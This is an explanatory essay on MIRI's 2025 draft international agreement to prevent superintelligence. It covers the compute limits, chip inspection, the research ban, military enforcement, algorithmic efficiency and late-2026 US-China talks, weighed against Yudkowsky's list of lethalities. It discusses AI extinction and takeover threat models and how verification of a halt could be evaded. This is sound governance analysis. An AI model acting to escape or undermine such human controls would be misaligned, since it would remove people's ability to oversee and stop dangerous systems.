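In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and to lower the cap as algorithms improved. He also wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that public communication and policy change had become the institute's top priority. Its leaders had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time, partly because far more people, including policymakers, had begun to discuss extinction risk in 2023. In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as convincing major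 powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, and added that nothing less would prevent disaster. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research internationally.

MIRI could favor an agreement without thinking it likely. If someone's estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds falls from 5% to 1%, while their estimate for a treaty rises from 2% to 3%, the treaty becomes the better option but will still probably fail.

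In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Two months later MIRI's technical governance team released a draft agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

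### What the draft would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents the draft agreement article by article, with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defended the plan in a shorter version for a 2026 conference. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Yudkowsky places the first critical try at roughly this level.

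AI improves because developers use more computation and find better algorithms. The draft limits both, because progress in one would continue if states stopped only the other. It measures computation by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
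| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from special exceptions such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The team would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The upper limit on training computation is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much, and between 50 and 100 models exceeded it in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them much further.

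States would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and place it in a declared site under inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so there would be little scope for forbidden training on undeclared chips.

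Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the declared sites, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to states outside the agreement. At the sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to check that the operators had described them correctly. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one.

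The restrictions on research are the most unusual part. States would ban work on much better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train a model across many small sites. Applied work, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

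The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. Any member could ask to inspect a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours of the council's decision. But either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, and the refusal itself would look suspicious.

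Members would normally respond to a violation with sanctions and similar pressure first. If that failed, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force, even in a country that had never signed the agreement. The team justifies this as self-defence and says it must not be a pretext for conquest or regime change.

### Whether this revises Lethality 4

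On one reading, the draft takes up the exception in Lethality 4. It would stop progress worldwide, in software by banning research and in hardware by banning better chips. Yudkowsky had said that anything less would only buy time, and Scher and colleagues agree. They estimate that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone, until the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

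On the other reading, MIRI changed its mind. Lethality 4 opens with the claim that people can't just decide not to build AGI, and according to Lethality 6, the few actors who have AGI *must* use it for a pivotal act. That is an odd thing to write if a treaty might be enough. One 2026 reviewer of the list thought Lethality 4 was probably wrong, and cited Yudkowsky and Soares's own book as evidence. The reviewer argued that serious governments could hold AI back for more than two years, even while algorithms improved. A commenter replied by pointing to the exception.

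Lethality 4 is a conditional, and MIRI still accepts it as worded, but has changed its estimate of whether governments could meet the condition. This change weakens Lethality 6 more, because Lethality 6 depends on the premise that ordinary politics cannot prevent the danger in time.

The draft also falls a little short of a "complete" halt. Factories would keep making chips, so the monitored stock could grow, although the council could cap production. On the strictest reading of Lethality 4, even this agreement would only delay the time limit.

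### Rare chips and large buildings

Frontier training is hard to hide because only a few companies can make the chips it needs. According to the draft's commentary, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Probably only two or three of TSMC's plants can run the process that most AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and two or three firms dominate the market for the specialized memory. China is building its own supply chain, which weakens this argument but does not yet defeat it.

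Intelligence services can easily find a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, and probably one with 10,000. The team is unsure about 1,000 and expects detection to be difficult below 100. The limit of 16 is therefore in the range where detection is hardest. That may matter little at first, because a frontier system needs thousands of chips, and a violator would have to gather them in one place or link many small sites.

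States have accepted comparable intrusions before. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras. In 1922 the naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of their largest warships. But the team says such precedents show only that a measure is possible, and nuclear controls have also failed. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread. The world has survived those four failures, but the team thinks it could not risk even one with superintelligence.

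### Algorithms that need less computing

A fixed limit on computing becomes weaker every year, because better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues put this reduction at a factor of three a year. Their figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

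That range makes a large difference over a long halt. Suppose a lethal system would take 10²⁸ operations with today's algorithms, which is ten thousand times the draft's upper limit. Nobody knows the real number, but the example shows how long the limit would keep such a system out of reach.

| How fast the computing needed falls | Years until a lethal system fits under the limit |
|---|---|
| By half every 5 months | 5.5 |
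| By a factor of 3 every year | 8.4 |
| By half every 14 months | 15.5 |
| By a factor of 1.2 every year, if the research ban mostly works | 50 |

The ban on research determines whether the halt lasts years or decades, but it is also the hardest part for inspectors to verify. States could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

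Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. An entirely different kind of AI would be harder to control by agreement. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm could run on roughly one gaming graphics card, inspecting data centres would not stop people from building one. The draft allows states to extend the research ban to other approaches, but intelligence services would find little evidence of a few people working on ordinary computers.

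Existing models have become a larger problem for the draft agreement since the team wrote it. The draft would let people keep running them, because in August 2025 it was not obvious to the team that they could do much to advance research towards superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development tasks. A state could now obey every limit on training and still use thousands of copies of an existing model to develop better algorithms. Inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, which the team considers much harder than detecting a training run. The team warned that such checks might become impossible if governments waited too long.

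### Reasons to cheat

A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own people, has no reason to build one in secret. But if it believes it can align a superintelligence, it will expect to gain enormously from building one and worry that a rival might do so first. The agreement would be most stable if all the major powers were pessimistic about alignment and each knew that the others were. Encouraging alignment research could weaken the agreement long before anyone had a method that worked.

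Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of somebody else's secret project succeeding against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. Keeping AI chips makes this worse, because a country that broke the agreement could start much sooner. If states destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The team accepted the risk of keeping the chips so that people could keep the benefits of present AI.

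The halt would also have to last. If it had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 46% chance of collapsing within twenty years. For a 90% chance of surviving that long, the yearly risk would have to be no more than about 0.5%. Threats of force would help against small countries, but an attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war. The agreement would therefore depend mainly on those two countries, which matter most, continuing to want it.

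### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name is misleading, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and China called it an AI dialogue in its statement. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

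US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims in more detail before a November summit in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists four, none of which would limit training: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents.

After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would rule out the MIRI draft or anything like it.

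On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He called on researchers to leave the "default path" but did not ask for a halt in the passages VOA quotes. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. OpenAI's pauses earlier that year had not bound its rivals.

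Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A channel for incidents would fit the first stage. The later stages are a long way off. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it licenses some. These controls use tools that the draft agreement also needs, but they target China, which would have to become an equal partner in running the agreement.

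### A singleton with one function

An enforced halt would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, though limited to one function. Its authority would extend even to states that never joined. Two governments would jointly hold the highest authority, so the halt would last only as long as they agreed. Many institutions would each do part of the work, as in Critch's pivotal process, and no laboratory would need overwhelming power.

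The agreement has a narrow function but requires broad powers. Officials would track chips around the world, read training code, question scientists and possibly decide how many AI chips factories may produce. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse some of these powers. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That is a good reason to prefer the halt if superintelligence is close, but it is less reassuring to a researcher in a country that already watches its scientists, because the council's vetoes restrain what each great power does abroad and do little to protect its own citizens from it.

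### The critical try that remains

The halt is meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues mention possible conditions for lifting it, including an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and a single AI project under worldwide supervision. If that project then built a system able to kill everyone, it would be making the first critical try, and a failure would be as final as in Lethality 3.

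The project would have no careless competitor six months behind, so it could wait, repeat its tests and cancel the attempt if the results looked bad. It would no longer face a time limit, but it would still have only one attempt.

How much the extra time helps depends on what researchers can learn from the systems they still have. Under the draft, they would study models below the limits and older, larger ones. If Lethality 13 is right, some of the most important problems would not appear in any of these models, and even many years of success could mislead researchers. Christiano's confidence in experiments on weak systems gives more support to a halt. But he also relies on developers adjusting their methods as AI gradually improves, and a halt would stop that improvement until the supervised project resumed it.
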